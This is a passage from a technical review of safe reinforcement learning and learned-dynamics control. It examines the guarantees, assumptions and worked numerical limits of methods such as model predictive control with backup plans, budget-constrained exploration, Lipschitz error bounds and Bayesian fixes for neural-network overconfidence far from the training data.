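Proofs can also miss this distinction. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use a similar grid and Lipschitz margin to correct the actions of any learning agent. Their confidence-interval lemma holds with probability 1 − δ for each state and action separately, but their main theorem claims a result for all states together with the same probability. Using a β from the uniform bounds they cite would fix this step. Their method also needs a noise-free measurement at every point of a grid over the whole state space before learning starts,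 which is easy in a simulator but hard on a machine that some of those states would damage.

### Planning ahead with a way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) predict several steps ahead in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. In model predictive control, a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then plans again from the resulting state. Their version predicts a sequence of ellipsoids, each of which must contain the true state at its time step.

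They split the dynamics into a rough physical model h and an unknown error g, which a Gaussian process learns. Suppose the current state lies somewhere in an ellipsoid whose furthest point is a distance l from its centre. The linearised physical model turns this ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. The method then widens it by

βσ + L_g l + ½L_∇h l².

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second accounts for variation in g across the ellipsoid, and the third accounts for the curvature of h. Since the confidence bound is uniform, the true state lies in every ellipsoid of the sequence with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the sequence is.

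But the ellipsoids can grow quickly. In the one-variable machine, suppose that h(x, u) = 1.2x + u, that g has Lipschitz constant 0.3 and that βσ = 0.1 everywhere. An interval of half-width w becomes one of half-width 1.5w + 0.1, so a state that is known exactly at the start is uncertain by ±0.1 after one step and ±1.32 after five. Much of this growth is artificial, because a real controller would correct deviations as they occurred. Koller and colleagues therefore include feedback in the plan by specifying how the action will respond to deviations. If the response is −0.7 times the deviation, the half-width becomes about 0.87w + 0.1, and the uncertainty after five steps is ±0.38.

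The controller accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside a safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system forever. It then carries out the first action and looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old plan into the safe region and hands over to the backup controller. The controller therefore always has a plan that ends safely, and by induction the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the optimiser fails and performance drops.

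Safe return plans are usually too short to perform the task well. For example, a car can return to the centre of its lane in less time than it takes to prepare for a bend. Koller and colleagues therefore let the controller plan a second, longer trajectory with any prediction method, and require only that its first action match the safe plan's.

In pendulum simulations, Koller and colleagues measured how much the controller learned with planning horizons of one to five steps. With a horizon of one, it could only go one step beyond the safe region. Four steps worked best, and five was worse because the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region. The experiment again used β = 2. Its safe region was a cautious approximation of the backup controller's true region of attraction, which a learner on a real machine would not know. They acknowledge that such a region and controller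 are difficult to find for general systems.

### Keeping to a budget

Other methods define safety through a cost, such as 1 for each collision. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget D. This definition doesn't depend on a grid or a known safe region of states, so it suits problems with many state variables better.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies that keep to the cost budget D. A new policy can join the set only if its worst cost over all plausible models, plus an allowance for how far it differs from a policy already in the set, is within D. For the first n* episodes, the algorithm ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy visits the most uncertain states, because lower uncertainty lets more policies into the set. After that, it uses the best safe policy for the task. The paper's theorem guarantees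 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode keeps to the budget in expectation and the final policy is within ε of the best one reachable in a given number of expansions of the set.

The bound on n* grows with the sixth power of the episode length T, and T⁶ is 10¹² for 100 steps, so the theorem is again of little use for predicting learning speed. Computing the worst case over all plausible models is also intractable. As and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical algorithm is difficult to implement, and their version for camera images takes the worst case over the members of a neural network ensemble, a set of only a few functions to which the theorem doesn't apply.

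SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, explores while pursuing the task. It has a conservative policy, which may come from a simulator or old data, and an ambitious one that it is still learning. Before each ambitious action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum is below the budget D, it takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the action goes ahead if the forecast is 5.5 but not if it is 6.5. The argument for safety resembles that of Koller and colleagues, since the controller takes a risky action only when it could still switch to the conservative policy afterwards without exceeding the budget.

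The forecast doesn't search for the worst plausible model. It uses the mean prediction μ and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step, equal to the length of the vector σ times

C · η/(1 − η) · (1 + √d) β/R.

Here C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel's highest value, d is the number of state variables, and R is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics. The discount factor η, such as 0.99, makes later costs count for less. Dividing by R makes sense because a prediction error much smaller than the Gaussian noise hardly changes where the system is likely to go.

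With η = 0.99, d = 4, β = 10, R = 0.1 and C = 1, the penalty is 29,700 times σ. Even if σ were 0.001 at every step, the penalties would add up to about 3,000, while the true discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The conservative policy would take over immediately. The system would remain safe, but the learner would collect data only from states the conservative policy visits. The neural-network version of SOOPER computes σ from ensemble disagreement, and Theorem 1 applies to it only if that disagreement satisfies a uniform bound.

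The ambitious policy trains on episodes simulated with the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated episode ends wherever the conservative policy would have taken over, and the reward at that point is a cautious estimate of the conservative policy's future reward, so the ambitious policy learns to avoid the handover only if it can do better without it. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. ActSafe has no such guarantee while it is exploring.

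### Checking a finite number of models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst case over infinitely many models with a finite check. Their method, SBSRL, draws M functions at random from the Gaussian process prior and accepts a policy only if it keeps to a slightly reduced budget on all of them. If at least one sample lies within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, then the policy is also safe on the true system, provided that the budget is smaller by

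ζ√d · T²C/R,

where C is now simply the highest cost per step. As data arrive, the algorithm clips the samples to the current confidence band, which can only bring the close one closer to the truth.

The number of samples must be large enough to include a close one with probability 1 − δ:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(½B² + φ))).

If a single sample is close with probability p, then all M samples miss with probability (1 − p)^M. Setting this to δ and substituting p = exp(−d(½B² + φ)) gives the formula. The quantity φ depends on the kernel and on ζ, and is defined so that a random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ). The factor exp(−½B²) accounts for the target function having norm B instead of being zero. Similarly, a standard normal variable is exp(−½B²) times as likely to fall very near B as very near 0. All d components of the dynamics must be close at the same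 time, which multiplies the exponent by d.

Ignoring φ can only make M smaller. A single input gives a lower limit on φ, because a function that stays within ζ of zero everywhere must also do so at that input. If the kernel gives each value a variance of 1 and ζ = 0.1, the function is within ζ of zero at that input with probability 8%, so φ is at least 2.5. The table shows both versions for δ = 0.01.

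| State variables d | Norm bound B | Samples with φ ignored | Samples with the lower limit on φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 425 |
| 4 | 2 | 13,700 | 340 million |
| 1 | 10 | 2 × 10²² | 3 × 10²³ |

The theorem needs a much smaller ζ than 0.1, because the reduction in the budget must not exceed the spare budget that the initial safe policy leaves. For R = 0.1, T = 100, d = 4, C = 1 and a spare budget of 10, ζ must be below 0.00005. With B = 2, M is then at least 5 × 10²¹, so although the theorem is correct, nobody can run the algorithm as stated on such a problem. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers. They also discuss drawing new samples from the updated Gaussian process, which could reduce M as data accumulate.

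Scenario optimisation also checks constraints on random samples. Its guarantee covers systems drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so it resembles the Bayesian bounds for functions drawn from the prior. Vignola and colleagues need so many samples because their guarantee covers any one fixed system with norm at most B.

SBSRL also handles exploration differently from SOOPER, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. SBSRL requires each policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty, which has no effect when the best policy for the task already does so. Learning stops when no safe policy can meet this requirement, at which point the uncertainty is low wherever a safe policy can go. The final policy is then near-optimal among the safe policies that the learner could reach by gradual changes from its starting policies. The theorem doesn't cover any better policy that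 may exist but can be reached only through unsafe ones.

### Safety at every state and safety on average

Berkenkamp et al. and Koller et al. guarantee that the system never enters a forbidden state. Yang et al. define safety just as strictly. They confine the learner to a zone of state–action pairs. From any pair in the zone, every next state possible under the uncertain model, however unlikely, satisfies the constraints and has at least one action that forms another pair in the zone.

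ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL guarantee a bound only on the expected total cost. A policy that causes damage of 100 in one run out of 100 and none in the rest has the same expected cost as one that causes damage of 1 in every run. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't bound the cost of each individual run.

A small budget limits the chance of a collision. If every collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the probability of a collision is at most 1% per episode, since the expected number of collisions is at least the probability of having one. Over 1,000 episodes, this still allows an average of ten collisions. Discounting weakens the limit for later collisions. With η = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only 0.05, so SOOPER's budget would allow it to be 20 times as likely as a collision at the start.

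The choice between the two definitions depends on the noise. The theorems about every state assume deterministic dynamics and allow noise only in the measurements. The expected-cost theorems allow Gaussian noise in the dynamics. With such noise, no controller can be guaranteed to avoid a forbidden state forever, because the noise is unbounded and a large enough disturbance will eventually occur. For the pendulum in the wind, a guarantee about every state would require a limit on the strength of the gusts.

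*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proves a still weaker guarantee. Its setting includes an opponent, such as another driver, who also influences the next state. The bound lets the total constraint violation during learning grow, as long as the average per episode tends to zero. A learner could violate the constraint in each of its first 100 episodes, then never again, and still meet this condition. That may be acceptable for a recommender system, but the early violations could destroy a robot.

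In all the methods that guarantee safety throughout learning, 1 − δ is the probability that the whole learning process is safe, so a single failure of the confidence bound can make any number of episodes unsafe.

### What the methods assume at the start

All of these methods need something safe to begin with, and they differ in how much.

| Method | What it keeps safe | What must be safe before learning | Noise in the dynamics |
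|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | every state | a policy that stabilises the system near the goal | none |
| Koller and colleagues | every state | a backup controller and a region that it never leaves | none |
| As and colleagues | expected cost per episode | at least one policy within budget on the true system | Gaussian |
| Wendl and colleagues | expected discounted cost per episode | a policy within budget on every model plausible at the start | Gaussian |
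| Vignola and colleagues | expected cost per episode | a policy within budget, with room to spare, on every model plausible at the start | Gaussian |

They also all assume that the kernel suits the true dynamics, that the user knows a bound B on the norm, and that the learner observes the full state and knows the constraint or cost function. Most also need Lipschitz constants, although the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues does not. The three budget methods also reset the system to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both list learning without such resets as an open problem.

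The safe starting policy is the hardest of these assumptions to do without. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing can discover a dangerous action only by trying it. As and colleagues call the assumption crucial and suggest getting the policy from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. In their experiments with camera images, they instead let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps during which violations didn't count. A factory could do this with a robot behind a fence, but it doesn't help where even one violation is unacceptable.

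A policy from a simulator is safe on the real system only if the simulator is accurate enough wherever that policy goes. Wendl and colleagues require a known limit on the gap between simulation and reality at every state and action. Vignola and colleagues use the norm bound B for the same purpose, and their starting policy must be safe for every function within B√k of the prior mean. If k = 1 and B = 10, the next state could be up to 10 units from the prediction in each variable, and for most machines no policy is safe with that much error. A small B makes a safe policy much easier to find, but someone must justify it before the learner collects any data.

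## Theory: error bounds from a Lipschitz constant

Engineers who cannot justify a limit on the RKHS norm may still be able to say how steeply a machine's response can change, which is what a Lipschitz constant L measures. Together with a limit E on the size of the measurement noise, L gives an error bound without any kernel. If a measurement at x₁ returned y₁, then

y₁ − E − Lr ≤ f(x) ≤ y₁ + E + Lr,

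where r is the distance from x₁ to x. Plotted over x, these limits form a cone that widens away from the measurement. Every measurement gives such a cone, and f(x) must lie inside all of them. With L = 2 and E = 0.1, a measurement of 1.0 at a distance of 0.3 puts f(x) between 0.3 and 1.7. If another measurement, 0.2 away from x, returned 1.5, then f(x) is also between 1.0 and 2.0, so it must be between 1.0 and 1.7.

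Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, prove that the same information allows no tighter bound, because functions consistent with L, E and all the data come arbitrarily close to both ends of the interval. They work in set-membership identification, a branch of control theory whose methods keep the set of all systems consistent with the data and the assumptions. This is the set F from the three-step argument, and it is certain to contain the true system if L and E are right.

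These error bounds don't assume a probability distribution for the noise. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, then after 100 measurements at one input the intervals overlap in a range of only about ±0.002, because some measurements come close to each extreme. If a faulty sensor adds 0.05 every time, the range stays at ±0.1 but still contains the true value. The sub-Gaussian bounds don't allow such a constant error.

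*Conservative decision-making and inference in uncertain dynamical systems* (Calliess, 2014) extends the approach to handle errors in the inputs, known limits on the function's values, and Hölder continuity, which replaces Lr with Lr^α for some α between 0 and 1. Hölder continuity allows functions such as √x, which is infinitely steep at zero. Calliess calls the method "kinky inference" because it also works for functions with kinks.

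A Lipschitz constant is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. Under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, a function with norm at most 10 has a slope of at most 14.1. But a bounded slope does not imply a bounded norm, since |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but is not in the kernel's function space because of its kink at 0. The weaker assumption gives wider intervals. If two noise-free measurements 0.2 apart both return 0, a Lipschitz constant of 14.1 allows values up to ±1.41 halfway between them, while a norm bound of 10 allows only ±0.14.

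### Getting L from physics

For the pendulum, L follows from the equation of motion. With the earlier mass and length, the angular acceleration is 9.8 sin ψ − λψ′ + u. It changes by at most 9.8 per unit of angle, λ per unit of speed and 1 per unit of torque. An engineer who knows only that λ is at most 1 can therefore use L = √(9.8² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 9.9.

Using a single constant for all three inputs makes the error bound looser than necessary. Raising the torque by 0.1 changes the acceleration by 0.1, but L = 9.9 allows for a change of 0.99. Milanese and Novara tighten the bound by rescaling each input according to a rough estimate of how steeply the function depends on it.

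Bounding the error of an existing model helps much more. Suppose a model of the pendulum is right except that it uses λ = 0.5, and the true value is between 0.1 and 1. The model's error is (0.5 − λ)ψ′, which changes by at most 0.5 per unit of speed, so L falls from 9.9 to 0.5. Milanese and Novara proposed this for any fitted model, including a neural network. They apply the cones to the differences between the measurements and the model's predictions, then add the resulting interval to the prediction.

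### A safety rule that doesn't depend on the Gaussian process

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which Fiedler and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the cones to tune a machine safely. Here f(x) is the machine's performance in a whole trial with settings x, such as controller gains, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least h. The user supplies a few settings that are known to be safe. After each measurement yᵢ at a setting xᵢ, the algorithm adds to the safe set every x for which

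yᵢ − E − L·d(xᵢ, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings. With h = 0, L = 2 and E = 0.1, a measurement of 1 adds every setting within 0.45 of xᵢ.

Every setting that the rule adds is safe. The noise never exceeds E, so f(xᵢ) ≥ yᵢ − E, and the Lipschitz constant gives f(x) ≥ f(xᵢ) − L·d(xᵢ, x). Together these give f(x) ≥ yᵢ − E − L·d(xᵢ, x), which is at least h for any setting the rule adds. Since the algorithm tries only settings from the safe set, it never tries an unsafe one.

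A Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but the safety proof doesn't use it. A wrong kernel or an arbitrary β = 2 can therefore make the search less efficient but not unsafe. The guarantee is also deterministic, with no failure probability δ, so the only remaining doubt is about L and E.

Fiedler and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Near the threshold, noise can push a measurement below h even though the setting is safe, and an operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. They suggest using twice the true noise limit for E to prevent this, which makes the rule more cautious. LoSBO also lacks a proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting, and they suspect that it fails to explore on some unusual functions, though it explored well in their simulations.

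L can be much harder to judge for a whole trial than for a single step. In the one-variable machine from before, the next state is 1.2x + u, and the setting is the gain k in u = −kx. Starting from x = 1, the state after 100 steps is (1.2 − k)¹⁰⁰. At k = 0.2 this state is 1 and changes at a rate of 100 per unit of k. At k = 0.1 it is about 13,800 and changes at a rate of 1.25 million per unit of k. The state after one step changes by only 1 per unit of k, so an engineer who set L from a single step would certify gains that make the machine unstable.

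### Keeping a neural network's plans near its data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the error of a neural network dynamics model g to plan robot motions. The true dynamics f must be deterministic, and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. At any state–action pair, the error is at most the error at the nearest training point plus L times the distance to it. In a region D where every pair lies within b of a training point, and the error at the training points is at most e, this gives

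‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε = Lb + e.

D consists of balls of radius r around the training points, excluding any points the network fits badly. The planner accepts a step only if it lies within r − ε of a training point, which leaves a margin of ε before the edge of D. This requires r to be larger than ε. Since b is at most r, that is guaranteed whenever L is below 1 and r is above e/(1 − L).

One-step errors would still add up over a long plan, as they did in the ellipsoid method of Koller and colleagues. The controller prevents this by correcting the deviation at every step. It observes the actual state, which is within ε of the planned one, and chooses the action that the network predicts will lead exactly to the next planned state. The true next state is then also within ε of the plan, however long the plan is. The plan is safe if no obstacle comes within ε of it.

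Such an action exists in general only if the robot has at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with a velocity command for each joint qualifies, but the pendulum doesn't, because it has two state variables (angle and speed) and only one control (torque).

The proof also seems to have a gap. The correction changes the action as well as the state, and the combined change can exceed the planner's margin of ε. The corrected pair could then lie outside D, where the error bound doesn't apply. A margin that also covers the largest possible correction, which the planner already computes, would close the gap.

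Knuth and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor with six states and six controls. Training the network on 9 million transitions gave ε = 0.134, in a space where each position coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The real path stayed within about 0.01 of the plan, so the bound was more than ten times the actual deviation. None of 500 plans around obstacles led to a collision. An ordinary planner using the same kind of network without the distance check had an average maximum deviation of over 10.

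For a simulated arm with seven joints, the bound was much closer to the actual error. The largest deviation in 20 plans around a table was 0.107, with ε = 0.111. The arm never hit the table, but here the planner checked for collisions only at random points near the path, so the safety guarantee was incomplete.

### Estimating L from data

We cannot derive the Lipschitz constant L of a neural network's error from an equation of motion, so we have to estimate it from data. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two measurements. Calliess (2017) notes in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* that, without noise, this estimate never exceeds the true L, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on L.

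Noise, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. If E = 0.1, two measurements of a constant function taken 0.01 apart can differ by 0.2, which gives a slope of 20. As the data get denser, the estimate grows without limit. Calliess therefore subtracts 2E from each difference before dividing by the distance. For the function |cos 2πx| + x, with noise of up to ±0.5 and Hölder exponent 0.5, the naive estimate was 128 and the corrected one 2.4. The true constant is at least 2.57, so the corrected estimate gives much more useful intervals but is slightly too low.

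Calliess proves that predictions made with the corrected estimate of the Lipschitz constant converge to the true function, up to an error set by the noise, as the data become dense everywhere. The theorem's error bound contains the true constant as well as the estimate, so a controller with finite data can't compute the bound.

Data can still show that a guess for L or E is too small, which happens when two measurements at inputs a distance r apart differ by more than Lr + 2E. Milanese and Novara use this to find which combinations of L and E the data rule out, and they stress that the remaining combinations may fail on future data. In practice, they set L to the steepest slope of a preliminary model, such as a neural network. This is reasonable for prediction but does not prove anything about the real system.

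The estimate of L is least reliable where a careful learner has no data. Suppose that air resistance on the pendulum is cω² at speed ω, and that the learner has seen only speeds up to 1. The steepest slope in that range is 2c. With L = 2c, the cone from the measurement at ω = 1 allows a resistance of at most 5c at ω = 3, but the true value is 9c. Checking the slope at higher speeds requires measurements there, and those measurements must already be safe. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimation for this reason. In their experiments they knew the function, so they could compute L on a fine grid and add 10%. For real machines, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulator.

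Knuth and colleagues estimate an upper limit on L from samples, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, record the steepest slope in the batch, and repeat this for many batches. If the slopes have a finite upper limit, the batch maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution that ends at that limit. They fit this distribution, test the fit, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true L with probability ρ. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of the network, so the whole guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 93% for their choice of ρ = 0.975.

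That probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, as they acknowledge. With finite batches, the method can miss a steep region. If the region fills 0.001% of the domain, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 random points all miss it, and a fit to the smooth data from elsewhere can look excellent. The first of the two arm models used only 275 points for this step, in a 14-dimensional space.

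High dimensions make the estimate less reliable because random points are rarely close together. Two random points in a 12-dimensional unit cube lie within 0.1 of each other with a probability of about 1 in 750 billion. The estimate therefore relies on slopes averaged over long distances, which a short steep stretch barely changes. The 93% is best read as conditional on the error being about equally smooth throughout the domain.

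### Contacts and collisions

Some dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a ball moves towards a hard wall at 1 metre per second and bounces back at the same speed. Its velocity at the next time step is −1 if it reaches the wall within the step and 1 if it doesn't. Two starting positions a millimetre apart can therefore lead to velocities that differ by 2, which is a slope of 2,000. If the positions are a micrometre apart, the slope is 2 million. Assuming Hölder continuity instead doesn't help, because it also rules out jumps.

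A real wall deforms slightly, so L is finite but very large. With L = 2,000 and noise-free data every centimetre, the predicted velocity halfway between two measurements could be off by 10 metres per second. Milanese and Novara mention using a different L in each region, which could limit the large error bounds to the area near the wall, but they warn that finding suitable regions may not be easy. A robot can treat the wall as an obstacle if it must avoid all contact, but not if it has to grasp or walk.

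### How much data the bound needs

Even with a known L, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. Suppose that L = 1, there is no noise, and the error must be at most 0.1 everywhere in a unit cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. If the measured values happen to be equal, every point of the cube must lie within 0.1 of a measurement. Each measurement covers a small cube of side 0.2, so the learner needs 5ᵈ measurements, which is 25 for two inputs and about 9.8 million for ten. The arm has 14 inputs and would need 6.1 billion, which would take almost two years at 100 measurements per second.

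A good initial model reduces the number of measurements needed, because L is then the Lipschitz constant of the model's error alone. For ten inputs, L = 0.5 reduces the 9.8 million measurements to 59,049. With L = 0.2, a single measurement at the centre of the cube is enough for any number of inputs. But the smaller L is, the more the guarantee depends on L being right, and for a neural network L is an estimate of the kind just described.

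The other option is to cover only part of the space. For their first arm model, Knuth and colleagues used 2,475 training points, collected along an expert's trajectories and at small random deviations from them. The planner then kept the arm close to those trajectories. With this approach, the bound requires a practical amount of data for motions similar to the expert's, but a task that leads far from them needs new data, and the bound does not show whether collecting those data is safe.

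## Theory: why neural networks are overconfident far from their data

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and many dynamics models output a variance alongside each predicted state. These numbers can be informative near the training data, but far away they depend mostly on the network's architecture. Using them would still be simpler than measuring the distance to the training points separately from the network, as Knuth and colleagues' planner for their robot arm does.

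### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on/off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes one such function in each.

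Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on the output is a straight line in α.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that a classifier's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Its confidence is the largest probability. In the last region, each score changes along the ray at its own constant rate. For almost every direction these rates differ, so the gap between the highest score and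 the others grows in proportion to α, and the probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no region gives two classes identical slopes.

A two-class network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and scores max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) shows the effect. At the point (1, 0.9) the scores differ by 0.1, and the confidence in the first class is 52.5%. At (10, 9) it is 73%, and at (100, 90) it is 99.995%, even if all the training data lay within a distance of 2 from the origin. The theorem's exceptions also appear here. The confidence stays at 50% along the diagonal, where the scores are equal, and when both inputs are negative, because both scores are then zero. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that normal training would produce identical slopes in every region that extends to infinity.

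Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. It divides every score by a constant fitted to held-out data, which only changes how far away the network becomes overconfident. With a constant of 10, the toy network reaches 99.995% confidence at (1000, 900) instead of (100, 90).

Radial basis function networks do become uncertain far from their data. Each score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to a training point, so all the scores fade to zero far from the data and the class probabilities approach equality. For two classes with γ = 1 and weights that differ between the classes by at most 10 in total, a bound from Hein and colleagues implies that the confidence is within one percentage point of 50% at any input more than 2.5 from every training point.

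The theorem on ReLU networks is a limit result, so it does not give the distance at which confidence becomes excessive. It also requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values and robot joint angles are bounded. A particular network may therefore avoid excessive confidence in every state its machine can reach, but the theorem rules out any general argument that it must.

### The same problem in a dynamics model

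A dynamics model predicts numbers instead of classes. A typical network outputs a mean and the logarithm of a variance. Training adjusts both to make the observed transitions likely. Along a ray in input space, both outputs eventually become linear functions of distance.

Suppose air resistance on the pendulum is 0.1ω² at speed ω, and the training data stop at ω = 2. If the predicted mean continues at the slope it had there, it gives a resistance of 3.6 at ω = 10, where the true value is 10. Suppose also that the predicted log-variance is −5 at ω = 2, a standard deviation of 0.08. If the log-variance then falls by 0.5 per unit of speed, the standard deviation at ω = 10 is 0.011, and the error of 6.4 is nearly 600 standard deviations. If it rises by 0.5 instead, the error is still more than 10 standard deviations. When the network's last bend is at the edge of the data, both versions fit the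 data equally well, so the data provide no evidence for either variance at ω = 10.

Training fits this variance to the scatter in the data, so it was not designed to capture epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement is intended for that purpose, but far from the data it is also an extrapolation, because each member's prediction continues along its own straight line.

### A Bayesian last layer

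Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, propose a cheap repair. They train a two-class network as usual and keep every layer fixed except the last, whose weights w get a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. One way to obtain Σ is the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. If φ(x) is the vector of features that enters the last layer, the score has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. The probability of the first class is then approximately 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with

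z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far along a ray, φ grows in proportion to α. The numerator and the square root then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant and the confidence approaches a value below 1.

The toy network has features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), with mean weights 1 and −1. The table gives the confidence when each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Input | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer |
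|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| (100, 90) | 99.995% | 55.9% |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| (10, 0) | 99.995% | 95.4% |
| (100, 0) | 100% | 96.0% |

The theorem's cap on the limiting confidence depends only on the length of μ and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and here it is 98.9%. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit can be far above 50%, as the last row shows. The cap rises as Σ shrinks, and Σ generally shrinks as training data accumulate, even if none of the data come from far away. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, the limiting confidence along the direction (1, 0) is above 99.9999%. A user can widen Σ by assuming a larger prior variance, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Their proof covers only two classes, although their experiments with more classes gave similar results.

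*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, a follow-up by the same authors from the same year, traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of features. With finitely many features, the variance of the score grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. The fix is to add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features and has almost no variance near the data. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the confidence tends to uniform far from the data. Users can add it to a network after training.

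In regression, even the extension's standard deviation grows too slowly for the pendulum. The error from air resistance grows roughly as ω², while the standard deviation grows as ω with a Bayesian last layer and as ω^1.5 with the extension. The ratio of error to standard deviation therefore grows without limit, so no fixed scaling factor β covers the error at every speed.

### Features that collapse

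By contrast, the variance of a GP with the squared exponential kernel rises to its prior value as an input moves away from the data. But the kernel depends on distances between raw inputs, which are a poor measure of similarity between images because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change most of its pixel values. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the kernel to learned features, k(ψ(x), ψ(x′)), where ψ is a neural network.

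This works only if ψ maps unfamiliar inputs to features far from those of familiar ones, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of x₁, and the training data have x₂ between −3 and 3. A network can fit them perfectly by discarding x₂. The input (1, 1000) then has the same features as (1, 0), and the GP assigns it the same small variance. Researchers call this feature collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, uses this example to point out that the data do not determine whether discarding x₂ is a mistake. It is a mistake if x₂ is a patient's blood test result, because an extreme value matters, but not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

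Deep kernel learning can make collapse worse. It usually tunes the weights of ψ to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the GP assigns to the training data. Its logarithm contains a fit term and a penalty of ½ ln det(K + λI), where K is the kernel matrix and λ the assumed noise variance. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the fit term tends to a constant at convergence. Only the penalty is then left to reduce, so training pulls features together as far as the fit allows. For two measurements with λ = 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if their features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide.

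They compared two deep kernel methods on a standard test, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles should assign higher uncertainty to SVHN photographs of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random SVHN image receives a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 50% is chance. One method scored 49.8% with an unconstrained network and 95.9% with a network built to preserve distances. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

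*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) adds that maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit worse than ordinary training, and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network can avoid this. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov, 2025) lists other ways to train a deep kernel, such as training the network first and then freezing it. The determinant then no longer affects the network's weights, but a network can also discard an input during ordinary training, as the example with x₂ shows.

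### Keeping distances in the features

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty increases with the distance between an input and the training data. They split the requirement into two parts. The output layer must respond to distances between features, which a GP does, and the features must preserve distances between inputs:

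L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖,

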